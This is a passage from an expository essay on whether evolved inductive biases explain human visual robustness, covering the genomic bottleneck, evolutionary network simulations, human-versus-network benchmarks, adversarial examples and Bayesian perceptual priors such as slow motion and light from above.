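That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome (Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude). If the genome only listed connections, it could list about 160 million of the 100 trillion. Recording the strength of each connection as well would take a few more bits per connection.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Listing those connections at a little over 8 bits each takes about 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes. A genome can easily hold that, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

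The limit applies only to wiring that follows no pattern. If every neuron connected to its four nearest neighbours, one short rule would specify the wiring of a brain of any size. An animal cannot inherit an arbitrary table of connections the way an engineer can copy every weight from one network to another. But the limit does not restrict how much an animal can know at birth, as long as a compact set of rules can generate the necessary wiring.

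### What fits through the bottleneck

Convolutional networks show how much a rule can reduce the number of weights a network needs. Suppose a layer takes in a 224-by-224-pixel image and has one unit per pixel. If every unit connected to every pixel with its own weight, the layer would have about 2.5 billion weights. It needs only nine if every unit applies the same three-by-three filter to the pixels around it. Zador gives convolution as an example of the kind of constraint one would expect evolution to find in animals.

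We can infer from the arithmetic what sort of biases a genome can carry. It can specify cell types and rules for which types connect and over what distance. It can specify learning rules, such as strengthening a connection when the cells it joins are active together. It can specify objectives, by making some things pleasant and others painful before the animal knows what they are. It can also control timing, so that one circuit stabilises before another begins to learn from it. Each of these would take far fewer bits than a table of weights and would make an animal draw some conclusions from its experience more readily than others.

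Cells in a rat's hippocampus each become active when the rat is in a particular place, and together they act as a map. The map appears the first time young pups explore an open space outside the nest, so the tendency to form one seems to be innate. But the cells take on new places whenever the rat enters a new environment, so the content of the map is learned.

Animals can also inherit specific behaviour through their genomes. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different lengths and layouts, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes from cases like this that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. An animal that can do most things at birth has an advantage over a competitor that needs a month to learn them, if both end up equally good. Learning is useful when the details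 change too quickly for evolution to follow. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are.

If Zador is right, a network's training has to accomplish what both a child's learning and its ancestors' evolution did. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as supervised learning. A child needs far fewer labelled examples than a network does, but on this view its advantage looks smaller, because the child's total also includes data from the lives of countless ancestors.

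### Does a small genome favour general rules?

Zador also suggests that the genomic bottleneck might itself be useful. A genome with limited capacity can't store a separate response for every situation, so it has to keep rules that work across many of them. He notes that the visual and auditory cortices have quite similar wiring, as one would expect if the same rules built both. This reasoning applies learning theory's argument for simplicity to evolution, the outer loop.

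It has the same weakness, because a short rule that worked in the ancestral environment can be a shortcut. "Treat anything green as edible" takes fewer bits than a description of edible plants, and it would work well for an animal until the animal moved somewhere with poisonous leaves.

It is also unclear how tight the bottleneck is. One species of lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. Zador takes this as a hint that the small size of the human genome is an advantage, since evolution could have made it larger. But the same fact suggests that size isn't a hard limit, and a longer genome need not contain more information about wiring. Something else, perhaps how quickly selection can remove harmful mutations, might limit how much detail evolution can maintain.

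Some of what gets through the genomic bottleneck is very specific. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that simple developmental rules can easily produce repeated modules like those in the retina, but don't explain how a spider can build a web or why a rat fears the smell of foxes. A theory of the bottleneck has to account for both the repeated modules and these specific innate behaviours.

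### Networks grown from small genomes

Shuvaev and colleagues set out to show how simple rules could produce specialised abilities. Their method compresses a network's weights into a much smaller artificial genome, then expands that genome into the starting weights of a new network, which is meant to perform well without further training. They hypothesised that compression would keep the most useful features of the wiring, so the genome's small size could be an advantage. Good performance before training would show that a small genome can carry an innate skill, but it wouldn't by itself show that the skill survives blur, noise or a change of viewpoint.

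Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, measured a kind of robustness. Their networks read a string of bits and had to report, among other things, whether the last n bits contained an odd number of 1s, for every n up to some maximum. Each network was a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons. Once a module had learned the easiest version of the task, the researchers froze its internal wiring, added a copy, and moved on to the next version.

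The experiment compared two ways of setting the connections between modules. Ordinary training adjusted each connection separately, which takes 6,400 weights for every link between 80-neuron modules. The other method used a small second network as the genome, which computed the strength of each connection from the positions of the two neurons and the number of the module. The genome barely grew as the task became longer. When the researchers added random noise to the connections, networks with fewer than 60 neurons per module were more robust if their connections came from the genome. Larger modules were more robust under both methods.

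So the compressed networks could tolerate damage to their own wiring, which may be useful because living brains are noisy. But the noise test did not measure whether they could tolerate unfamiliar inputs. Another problem is that the researchers added the same absolute amount of noise to both kinds of network, although the two had weights of different sizes, and a given amount of noise disturbs a large weight proportionally less than a small one. The experiment also involved no natural selection. The researchers trained the genome by backpropagation, the standard method of training networks, which uses the error at the output to determine how to adjust each weight.

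Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, came closer to the cycle that Baldwin had in mind. They gave each network in a population some ordinary training, scored it afterwards, and bred the next generation from the best. The crucial detail is that the children got their parents' weights from before the training, plus a little random noise. They contrast this with earlier work, including that of Shuvaev and colleagues, in which they say that learned weights pass directly to the next generation. (They include Hinton and Nowlan in this criticism, which is a mistake, because the switch settings in that model die with the organism.)

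In one of the two tasks the researchers used to test the method, a network had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks that had evolved without learning, or learned without evolving, managed all 1,000. Networks bred for their performance after training, but tested without it, kept the pole up for 5.3 steps on average, no better than the 6.9 of an untrained network. Still, in a given situation, the bred networks pushed the cart in the same direction as the successful ones more often than chance would predict. Selection had apparently built some bias towards the right actions into the weights, but not enough to balance the pole.

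In the other task, a network learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Over 4,000 generations, the bred networks' performance before training stayed flat or got worse, but they became much quicker to train. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 epochs (passes through the data) to reach over 99% accuracy, while one from the last generation needed 148.

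This result shows that selection can improve a learner without improving what it can do at birth, but it only concerns learning speed. The networks were trained on the same facts that they had evolved with, and neither task tested them under distribution shift. Evolution also took far more training than it saved any one learner. With 100 networks in each generation and 100 epochs of training for each network, it used about 40 million epochs to save each later learner about 1,450, so it would take about 28,000 learners to make up the difference.

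I also suspect that selection caused only part of the speed-up. The weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and every generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, noise alone would increase the weights' standard deviation to about 0.6, more than ten times its initial value. The size of a network's starting weights can greatly affect how fast it learns. A control population with the same noise but randomly chosen parents would show how much of the speed-up came from selection.

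### Fitter is not the same as more accurate

The biases that evolution can build into a learner may not be the ones an engineer wants. Selection favours traits that help an organism leave offspring, so it favours accurate perception only to the extent that accuracy helps with that.

Mice respond defensively to looming shapes overhead, which may help them avoid birds of prey. Suppose that 5 out of 100 looming shadows are hawks, and that a mouse suffers one unit of harm from lost feeding time whenever it flees and 100 units whenever it ignores a hawk. A mouse that always flees is wrong about 95 of the shadows but suffers only 100 units of harm, compared with 500 for a mouse that never flees and is wrong about five. Selection would therefore strongly favour always fleeing, despite the many more errors.

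The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that selection shapes perception itself to guide useful behaviour, and that it generally doesn't favour seeing the world as it is. He rejects the kind of explanation in which the mouse sees perfectly well and is merely being cautious.

The argument from evolution depends on evolved biases helping with the distinctions engineers care about, not on perception being truthful in general. These are often distinctions that animals also need, such as telling a snake from a stick in poor light. The objection that evolved perception isn't always truthful matters more when errors have different consequences for engineers than they had for our ancestors, or when our ancestors had no reason to tell two things apart. If an inherited bias affects only when to act, engineers can adjust the decision to suit their own application, but if it has removed a distinction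 from perception, no later adjustment to the decision can recover it.

The simulations can't help settle this, because their designers defined fitness as accuracy. Turney rewarded organisms for giving the right labels, and Midler and Pan Vazquez selected the networks that performed best on the task. Natural selection might produce much stranger biases than these simulations did.

### Biases for an ancestral world

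The other worry is that evolved biases suit the conditions in which they evolved and may hurt performance in others. Mismatched biases hurt both Turney's population, which had strong but wrong instincts, and the networks whose tuned starting weights made them worse at finding remainders for unfamiliar divisors.

How well an evolved bias works in a new environment depends on which features of the ancestral world it relies on. A fear of foxes is useless where there are no foxes, but a bias that relies on solid objects keeping their shape when the light changes should work for photographs of cars, even though cars did not exist when the bias evolved.

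Evolution could also favour rules that withstand change, because selection acts over many generations and conditions differ between them. Suppose that animals relying on one visual cue leave 1.2 offspring each in a normal year but only 0.1 in the one year out of ten when the cue fails. Animals relying on a second cue leave 1.05 offspring each every year. After ten years the first group has shrunk to about half its original size (1.2⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.52), while the second has grown by about 63%. The first group does better in nine years out of ten but still ends up smaller, because growth multiplies from year to year and a single disaster can wipe out the gains.

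A lineage that has survived many such years has in effect been selected under distribution shift, unlike a model trained in the ordinary way on one collection of photographs. Whether this happened to animal vision is an empirical question. Hinton and Nowlan, Turney, and Midler and Pan Vazquez all kept the underlying task the same across generations, so their simulations couldn't have shown whether it did.

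## Whether biological perception really is more robust

Premise 2 is that biological perception generalises more robustly than trained networks do. This was clearly true for most kinds of disturbance when researchers first tested it carefully, but it is now true for only some. In some cases, the size of the human advantage depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

### The same images and the same 16 answers

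People and networks are hard to compare. A network trained on ImageNet chooses among 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred breeds of dog that most people couldn't name. People can also keep looking at a difficult picture, whereas a standard network processes it in a single pass.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, dealt with both problems. They grouped ImageNet labels into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, added up a network's probabilities for the labels in each category, and took the category with the highest total as its answer. People saw the same images for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise as in the cat-and-elephant test, and chose from the same 16 categories. Random guessing would score 6.25%.

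The experiment compared people with three networks trained on ordinary photographs, using 12 kinds of distortion. The networks did about as well as people when the images lost their colour or had it altered. People did slightly better at low contrast, and much better when images were noisy, blurred or rotated. As the images got worse, the networks also gave the same few answers more often, and with strong noise ResNet-152 labelled almost every image a bottle.

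Networks trained on distorted images consistently beat people on the exact distortion in their training data, but the improvement hardly carried over to other distortions. One network learned to handle salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, but performed at chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. In 2018, the human advantage was therefore largely an ability to handle distortions that a network had not trained on. Whether people had met similar conditions before is a separate question.

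### More training data closed most of the gap

Three years later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reported a larger comparison, which tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The best models were now more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including noise, low contrast and rotation. People were still more accurate on the other five: sketches, outlines, silhouettes, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture.

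The amount of training data made the biggest difference. The models had learned from between one million and about a billion images. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images was more accurate on average than people across the 17 test sets, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, beat them by a wide margin. In a statistical analysis of all 52 models, larger training sets were clearly associated with higher accuracy, while transformers had no significant overall advantage over convolutional networks.

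This surprised the researchers, who had expected the type of model to matter more. *Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022) warned of a "biological realism trap" and compared brain-like networks to aeroplanes with feathers. None of the models that behaved most like people had specifically brain-like components, such as recurrent connections, which feed signals from later stages of a network back into earlier ones.

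These results do not settle whether human vision is more robust, for two reasons. First, the experiments deliberately limited people to 200 milliseconds of viewing, so the models beat only hurried human vision. Second, a larger training set makes it harder to say what counts as a distribution shift. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text, had probably seen many grey or low-contrast pictures, though few with the stranger distortions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the test images being more familiar. That improvement is still useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the model would cope with something truly new.

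The benchmark also leaves out some of what people mean by robust vision. For example, it includes flat pictures turned on their side, but not objects seen from behind.

### Matching accuracy with different mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. To detect this, the 2021 comparison used error consistency, which measures how often two observers get the same images right or wrong, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

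error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 out of 100 images right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about four, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they share ten of their 20 errors, they agree on 80 images, and the error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. The error consistency would be 1 if they failed on the same images and 0 if their errors overlapped only as much as expected by chance.

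Most networks made errors similar to one another's and unlike people's. More accurate models made more human-like errors on the five sets where people were still ahead, but not on the 12 sets where the best models had overtaken people. Noisy Student was among the most accurate models but had poor error consistency with people, while CLIP's errors were much closer to people's.

Training data seemed to influence the errors more than architecture did. On pictures reduced to their edges, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different architecture trained on the same photographs. Its error consistency with another ResNet-50, trained on images repainted in the style of paintings, was only 0.10. The difference nearly disappeared for silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67), so the pattern does not always hold.

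Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) reanalysed the 2018 data in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* and found another difference. They looked at whether confusions ran mostly one way, as when an observer calls 10% of cats dogs but only 4% of dogs cats. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs, compared with 54% for networks, but the average imbalance was about four percentage points for people and 14 for networks. So people's mistakes were spread out, while networks' mistakes tended to be concentrated in a few categories, as ResNet-152's were in the bottle category.

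Training on noisy images reduced the size of these imbalances to the human level or below, without making them as widespread as people's. In a test of 15 newer models, every model family had a larger overall imbalance than people. The measure of how widespread the imbalances are counts even tiny differences, so random guessing by people might account for some of their broader pattern.

### What the elephant-skinned cat measured

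On the elephant-skinned cat and similar images, people's shape bias was about 74 percentage points higher than ResNet-50's. None of the 52 models in the 2021 comparison matched people's shape bias. But researchers have since raised serious doubts about the test.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identified three problems with the cue-conflict experiment, which tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or by texture. The supposed textures also carried colours and bits of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, so the texture category took up more of the image. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories as silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

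Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of setting two cues against each other. They used 800 photographs and 20 participants, and replaced the icons with written names. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them. Nine large tiles mainly disturb the overall outline, while 36 small ones also break up local parts such as a wheel or an ear. To remove fine texture, they applied a smoothing filter that kept most edges.

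| Share of ordinary accuracy kept | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The shuffling should barely affect a network that recognised objects by texture alone, because each tile still contains the texture. The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the tiles were small, so it must have relied heavily on local shapes. Better training of the same architecture recovered much of the loss, and CLIP almost matched people.

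The paper's title goes further than these results support. When the texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost about 2%, so the network still depended on texture much more than people did. By the paper's own measures, the filter left around half of the fine detail in place, so removing all of it could have reduced accuracy further. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, and some modern training methods alter images in similar ways, which might have prepared the newer networks for this test.

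Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often disagreed about the textures in the original test images. They also object to expressing shape bias as a ratio, because a model that correctly identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores 80%, the same as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. A model's shape bias can therefore rise merely because it has become worse at recognising texture.

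Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate images and records how high the correct label ranks among all the model's labels. A ResNet-50 with basic training gave texture 77% of the weight on the old images but 49% on the new ones. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, both favoured shape on the new test. However, separate images only test how well a model recognises each cue. A model could recognise both equally well and still follow texture when they conflict, which the elephant-skinned cat was meant to test.

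Other recent work also finds that the preference depends on training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn what images look like as well as how to label them, favour shape much more than traditional convolutional networks do. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found a similar shift when language guided the training of a vision model. Both used conflicting-cue images, so the objections to those images apply to these results too. Older networks do seem to have used texture more than people do, but there is no trustworthy figure for how much today's best models still differ from people when the cues conflict.

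### Why attacks on networks are easier

To make an adversarial example, an attacker who has a network's weights can calculate its gradient, which gives the effect on the network's error of making each pixel slightly brighter or darker. The simplest attack then changes every pixel a little in whichever direction increases the error:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the error at x)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one and ε is the size of the change to each pixel value.

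A simplified case shows why this is so effective. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose a network's score is just a weighted sum of these values, and all the weights have the same size, w. The attack shifts the score by 150,528 × εw, because every change pushes it the same way. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about √150,528 × εw, or 388 × εw. The attack therefore shifts the score about 388 times as far as equally faint noise. Real networks are more complicated, but many tiny changes can add up in the same way.

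Nobody can calculate the gradient of a living brain, since that would require knowing its connections and their strengths. An attacker could instead show someone many images and gradually refine the ones that worked best. This is feasible with a network. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes test images created for networks this way, with up to 11,000 candidates for each image. The study's human participants took about 20 minutes to judge 203 images. At that rate, a search of the same size on a person would take about 18 hours per image.

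Another experiment shows that an observer can look unusually fragile simply because the experimenter chose images at the edge of that observer's ability. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs or reduced their resolution until most people no longer recognised the object. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that, at that point, people's accuracy suddenly dropped by 71 percentage points and that of computer programs by only 14. Human vision therefore seemed to use features that the machines lacked. But the paper also reports that when researchers chose the crops by where a network failed, the network's accuracy dropped more sharply than people's.

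### People are not immune

Researchers do not have access to a brain's gradient, but they can partly get round this by designing adversarial perturbations on artificial networks and showing them to people or animals. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that such perturbations could fool people who had very little time to look. Veerabadran and colleagues found in 2023 that even small perturbations could shift human choices, although this is a weaker effect than reliably producing a wrong answer.

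Other experiments used adversarially trained networks, which learn to give the right answer on attacked images. In 2022, Guo and colleagues found that single neurons in the IT cortex of monkeys were about as sensitive to small perturbations as these networks. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks to find small image changes that altered what people perceived. Reznik and colleagues accept that such findings show that robust networks and biological vision share some sensitivities.

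These results put a lower limit on human vulnerability, because nobody had tailored the disturbances to each person's brain. Stronger attacks on people may well exist. The monkey result also suggests that any stability in what an animal perceives might come from the way the brain combines many neurons, rather than from unusually stable single neurons. Measuring one neuron at a time would not reveal this.

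In practice, networks are still seriously vulnerable to small, deliberate changes to an image. Reznik and colleagues list four of the strongest defended ImageNet classifiers, which scored between 71.0% and 79.7% on ordinary images. A standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4/255, or about 1.6% of its range, lowered their accuracy by 17 to 29 percentage points. People would hardly notice such changes. So human vision is far more robust to the attacks that engineers can currently build, but we don't know whether it would still be more robust if attackers knew as much about it as they do about the networks.

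### Robust without being human-like

If adversarial training made a network see more as people do, a robust network should also put unfamiliar images into the categories that people choose. Reznik and colleagues tested this with controversial stimuli, images designed to make two classifiers confidently disagree. For each one, they chose a pair of their four defended classifiers and gave each a different target, such as "golden retriever" and "race car". They then searched through the output of an image generator for a picture that minimised

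loss = −log P₁(golden retriever) − log P₂(race car)

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give their respective targets. The loss is low only if both probabilities are close to one. The search produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

The classifiers predicted individual people's choices with an accuracy of 48.6% to 51.3%, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same image matched the individual's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images where all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain.

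Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always disagree on an image made for them, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other. The average across the four classifiers therefore has to be 50%, even if people and networks classify most other images identically. The result is still informative because none of the four stood out. A classifier that matched human judgement well could have scored about 86% on its own images while the others scored much less.

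Classifiers that the images weren't designed to mislead give a better measure of the general gap between classifiers and people. The same four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made for other pairs. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make any of the images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap of 14 percentage points was measured on images from only eight ImageNet classes, which the researchers chose because they are hard for this kind of network. The experiment did not include large vision-language models, which might do better.

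Among the 17 networks, those that withstood attacks better were not significantly closer to people. This makes sense because adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer steady within a small distance of its training images. It gives little guidance on where the boundaries between categories should lie further away.

Greater robustness can even accompany less human-like behaviour. In the 2021 comparison, networks with stronger adversarial training had a more human-like shape bias but coped worse with ordinary distortions, and rotating an image by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%. Noisy Student was more accurate than people on distorted images but made errors unlike theirs. Resemblance to people on one test is therefore weak grounds for inferring that a network is robust, as is robustness for inferring that it sees as people do.

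### Clear pictures, basic questions

All of these tests measure object recognition, which is only one part of vision. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested large models that accept both images and text on basic visual tasks, such as following a line through a tangle, finding two identical figures or imagining a shape from another side. Its 388 questions cover 22 types of task, are based partly on textbooks and visual tests for children, and need little language or outside knowledge.

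Adults scored 94.1%, while the best of the 11 main models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%. In a pilot study, it was also roughly 20% behind six-year-olds. Yet Gemini 3 Pro had scored 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. On following lines from one end to the other, adults scored 89.5%, Gemini 13.2% and GPT-5.2 31.6%.

These scores date from January 2026 and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the 44-point gap may well be out of date. The format could also exaggerate the problem, because a person can trace a line with a finger while the model has to put its solution into words. Chen and colleagues made a second version in which models answer by drawing on the image. Image and video generators showed promise on this version, especially at tracking lines, but were not reliable.

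This benchmark shows that a model could do well at naming distorted objects and answering difficult questions about images while lacking visual skills that young children have. Its pictures are mostly clear, so it does not measure robustness to noise or attacks.

### Where people are still ahead

Premise 2 has to be judged separately for each kind of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Do people still have an advantage? | How large is it? |
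|---|---|---|
| Noise, low contrast, altered colour, rotation of a flat image | No, at least when people have only 200 ms to look | The best models were already ahead in 2021 |
| Blur, sketches, outlines, silhouettes | Yes in 2021 | Smaller for models trained on more data |
| Shape and texture in conflict | Probably | 74 points for ResNet-50 in 2018, on a disputed test; no reliable current figure |
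| Attacks designed for a particular network | Yes, against attacks that engineers can build now | Strong defended classifiers lose 17 to 29 points; a matching attack on a person isn't possible |

The first row is a serious problem for the simple version of the argument from evolution, because ordinary networks with no new brain-like mechanisms handled many distortions as well as people under time pressure. An evolved bias could still explain people's advantage in the other rows, but only if that advantage doesn't come from what they have seen during their lives.

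## The assumptions perception makes, and how they are measured

An evolved bias can explain people's remaining lead over machines only if we can identify a specific one. Vision scientists have measured several. They mostly study simple judgements, such as how fast a pattern moves or whether a surface bulges, because they can infer a person's assumptions from them.

An image doesn't contain enough information to determine the scene, so people have to make assumptions. For example, a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below can produce the same pattern of light and dark. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz described a percept (what a person sees) as a best guess based on sensory data and prior experience. In the modern, Bayesian version, the person sees the scene for which likelihood times prior probability is highest. In the example of the cats and elephants, the result depended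 entirely on the prior. In perception the evidence usually favours some scenes over others, but it is noisy, and the prior matters more as the noise increases.

### Why a car seems slower in fog

Faint patterns seem to move more slowly than bold ones. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explain this by assuming that the visual system's measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones.

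Suppose the measured speed is m, with noise of variance σ², and the prior is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero speed, with variance σₚ². The best estimate v is a compromise between the measurement and zero, and it minimises

(m − v)² / 2σ² + v² / 2σₚ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

v = m × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²)

As an illustration, take a measured speed of 8 degrees of visual angle per second (a thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees) and a prior with a standard deviation of 6:

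| Pattern | Standard deviation of noise | Share of measured speed kept | Perceived speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2 | 36/40 = 0.90 | 7.2 |
| Faint | 4 | 36/52 = 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Very faint | 6 | 36/72 = 0.50 | 4.0 |

With these numbers, the faint pattern would have to move 30% faster than the bold one to look equally fast. Weiss and colleagues suggest that this effect may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

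The same prior explains some errors of direction. A straight edge seen through a small hole reveals only its motion at right angles to itself, because sliding along its own length changes nothing in view. Many velocities therefore fit each edge, and the slowest is the one at right angles. People see a thin rhombus that slides sideways correctly at high contrast, but at low contrast it seems to move diagonally, which is slower and fits the edges nearly as well. A fat rhombus seems to move sideways or nearly sideways at either contrast. The model reproduces these results with one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior. No value of that number would make the model predict that people see the thin rhombus's motion more accurately than the fat one's. In a commentary published alongside the paper, Geisler concluded that human vision may be closer to optimal than researchers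 once believed.

Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence for their Gaussian prior, though, and their simple model didn't fit the contrast data closely. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, worked backwards from behaviour instead. Five people watched pairs of drifting striped patterns for one second and chose the faster, in 72 combinations of speed and contrast with 80 trials each. A person's inconsistency from trial to trial indicates how noisy the measurements are. The average error then gives the steepness of the prior, because for a smooth prior

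average perceived speed ≈ true speed + (slope of the log prior) × (noise variance)

All five priors fell as speed increased, but they gave high speeds much more probability than a Gaussian would. The resulting model had 18 parameters and fitted the choices almost as well as separate curves for every condition, which needed 144 parameters. The Gaussian model fitted significantly worse, and for one person it was barely better than chance.

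None of this evidence shows whether the prior is evolved or learned. *Representation of environmental statistics by neural populations* (Ganguli and Simoncelli, 2010) compared human speed judgements with a prior inferred from motion-sensitive neurons in macaques. Even a perfect match between the species would not settle the question, because people and macaques share ancestors and also grow up in surroundings that mostly stay still. Settling it would require raising animals in a world of fast motion.

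### Light from above

Researchers have tested another assumption in the same way, that light comes from above. If you turn a photograph of a footprint upside down, the print often seems to stick out of the sand. The shading now fits either a raised print lit from above or a hollow one lit from below, and most adults see the raised one.

Stone (2011), in *Footprints Sticking Out of the Sand (Part II)*, estimated how strongly 171 children aged between four and ten assume that light comes from above. The children looked at ten shaded pictures and symbols, each shown both ways up, and said whether the shape went in or out. The estimate, called a prior, is 1 for a child who always assumes overhead light and 0.5 for a child with no preference. The average prior was 0.70 for pictures and 0.63 for symbols, and both rose by about 0.035 per year of age. Extrapolating these trends to younger ages gives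 a prior of 0.5 at 1.6 years for pictures and 3.6 years for symbols.

That seems to favour learning, but Stone accepts that the data can't distinguish learning from a preset developmental timetable. The children's answers may also have become less erratic without any change in the prior. Extending the trend back to infancy is doubtful too, because in a 1985 experiment seven-month-olds, though not five-month-olds, responded to a shaded picture as if the light came from above.

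The direct test of whether the assumption that light comes from above is innate is to raise an animal lit from below. Hershberger did this with chickens in 1970, and they still interpreted shading as if the light came from overhead. If that result is right, the chicken's prior is innate in a strong sense, since it developed even though the animal's experience contradicted it. But Stone also cites experiments that Hess reported in 1950, in which chicks lit from below for their first seven weeks seemed to learn the opposite assumption. Because these two old experiments disagree, they are weak evidence for any conclusion, even about chickens.

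Experience can change the prior in people. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) found in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* that it shifted when people actively interacted with a scene that contradicted it. The shift carried over to a different task, so people hadn't just memorised answers for the training scene. But the change may not reach every stage of vision. In *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, people trained by sight and touch in an environment that contradicted their assumptions. Afterwards, their judgements of shape showed some change in the light prior, but their speed at finding a shaded object among others showed none.

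The chicken and human results don't have to conflict, even if Hershberger was right. People could inherit a prior that training later shifts, and species may differ in how much experience can change it. The human experiments do rule out an assumption that no experience can revise.

The assumption that light comes from above also seems to be fairly weak. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* describes a 2011 finding that visible cues to the light's real direction matter more than this assumption. People rely on the assumption mainly when a picture contains few other cues.

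### Horizontal and vertical edges

Orientation is the best case for checking a prior, because researchers can count the edges at each orientation in photographs and compare the counts with the prior that people seem to use. Photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones.

In the main experiment, five people compared two groups of small striped patches and judged which group was tilted more clockwise on average. The patches in one group all had the same tilt, while those in the other varied widely. The variable group looked up to 12 degrees closer to horizontal or vertical than it was. The prior inferred from people's errors and inconsistency, as with speed, peaked at horizontal and vertical. Tomassini, Morgan and Solomon separately found, in *Orientation Uncertainty Reduces Perceived Obliquity*, that making orientations more variable pulls perception towards the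 same two directions.

The counts from photographs had peaks in the same places and of similar height. When the researchers used the photographic distribution as the model's prior, with nothing left to adjust, the model predicted the five people's combined answers even better than it had with the prior fitted to those answers.

The evidence is mixed on whether this prior is innate or learned. The fitted priors matched photographs of nature better than photographs of man-made scenes, which may suggest adaptation over a very long period. Twelve-month-old infants already see fine detail better in horizontal and vertical patterns than in diagonal ones, but a year is ample time to learn that vertical edges are common. The advantage also keeps growing into adulthood, and depriving kittens of normal visual experience changes how their neurons respond to orientation. Most plausibly, development supplies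 a rough preference and experience refines it, although no experiment on people has separated the two.

### Neurons that suit natural images

The brain can represent a prior implicitly, through how many cells it has of each kind, rather than as a separate table of probabilities. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, sensory systems use their limited neurons and electrical signals to represent what they usually encounter. In V1, more cells prefer horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones, and those cells respond to a narrower range of orientations. In simulations of a population like this, simply averaging the cells' preferred orientations, weighted by how active each cell is, produces much the same errors that people make.

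Ganguli and Simoncelli turned this idea into a numerical prediction. In the simplest version, the smallest difference a person can detect is inversely proportional to how common the feature is. If vertical edges were twice as common as edges at 45 degrees, the smallest tilt people can notice should be half as large near vertical as near 45 degrees. They compared human sensitivity with the distribution of orientations in natural images and with the distribution implied by recordings from neurons.

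Olshausen and Field had asked in 1996 whether the statistics of natural images could explain why V1 cells respond to edges in the first place. They had a program describe small patches of nature photographs as sums of basic patterns, and adjusted the patterns to minimise

error in rebuilding the patch + λ × cost of the patterns' activity

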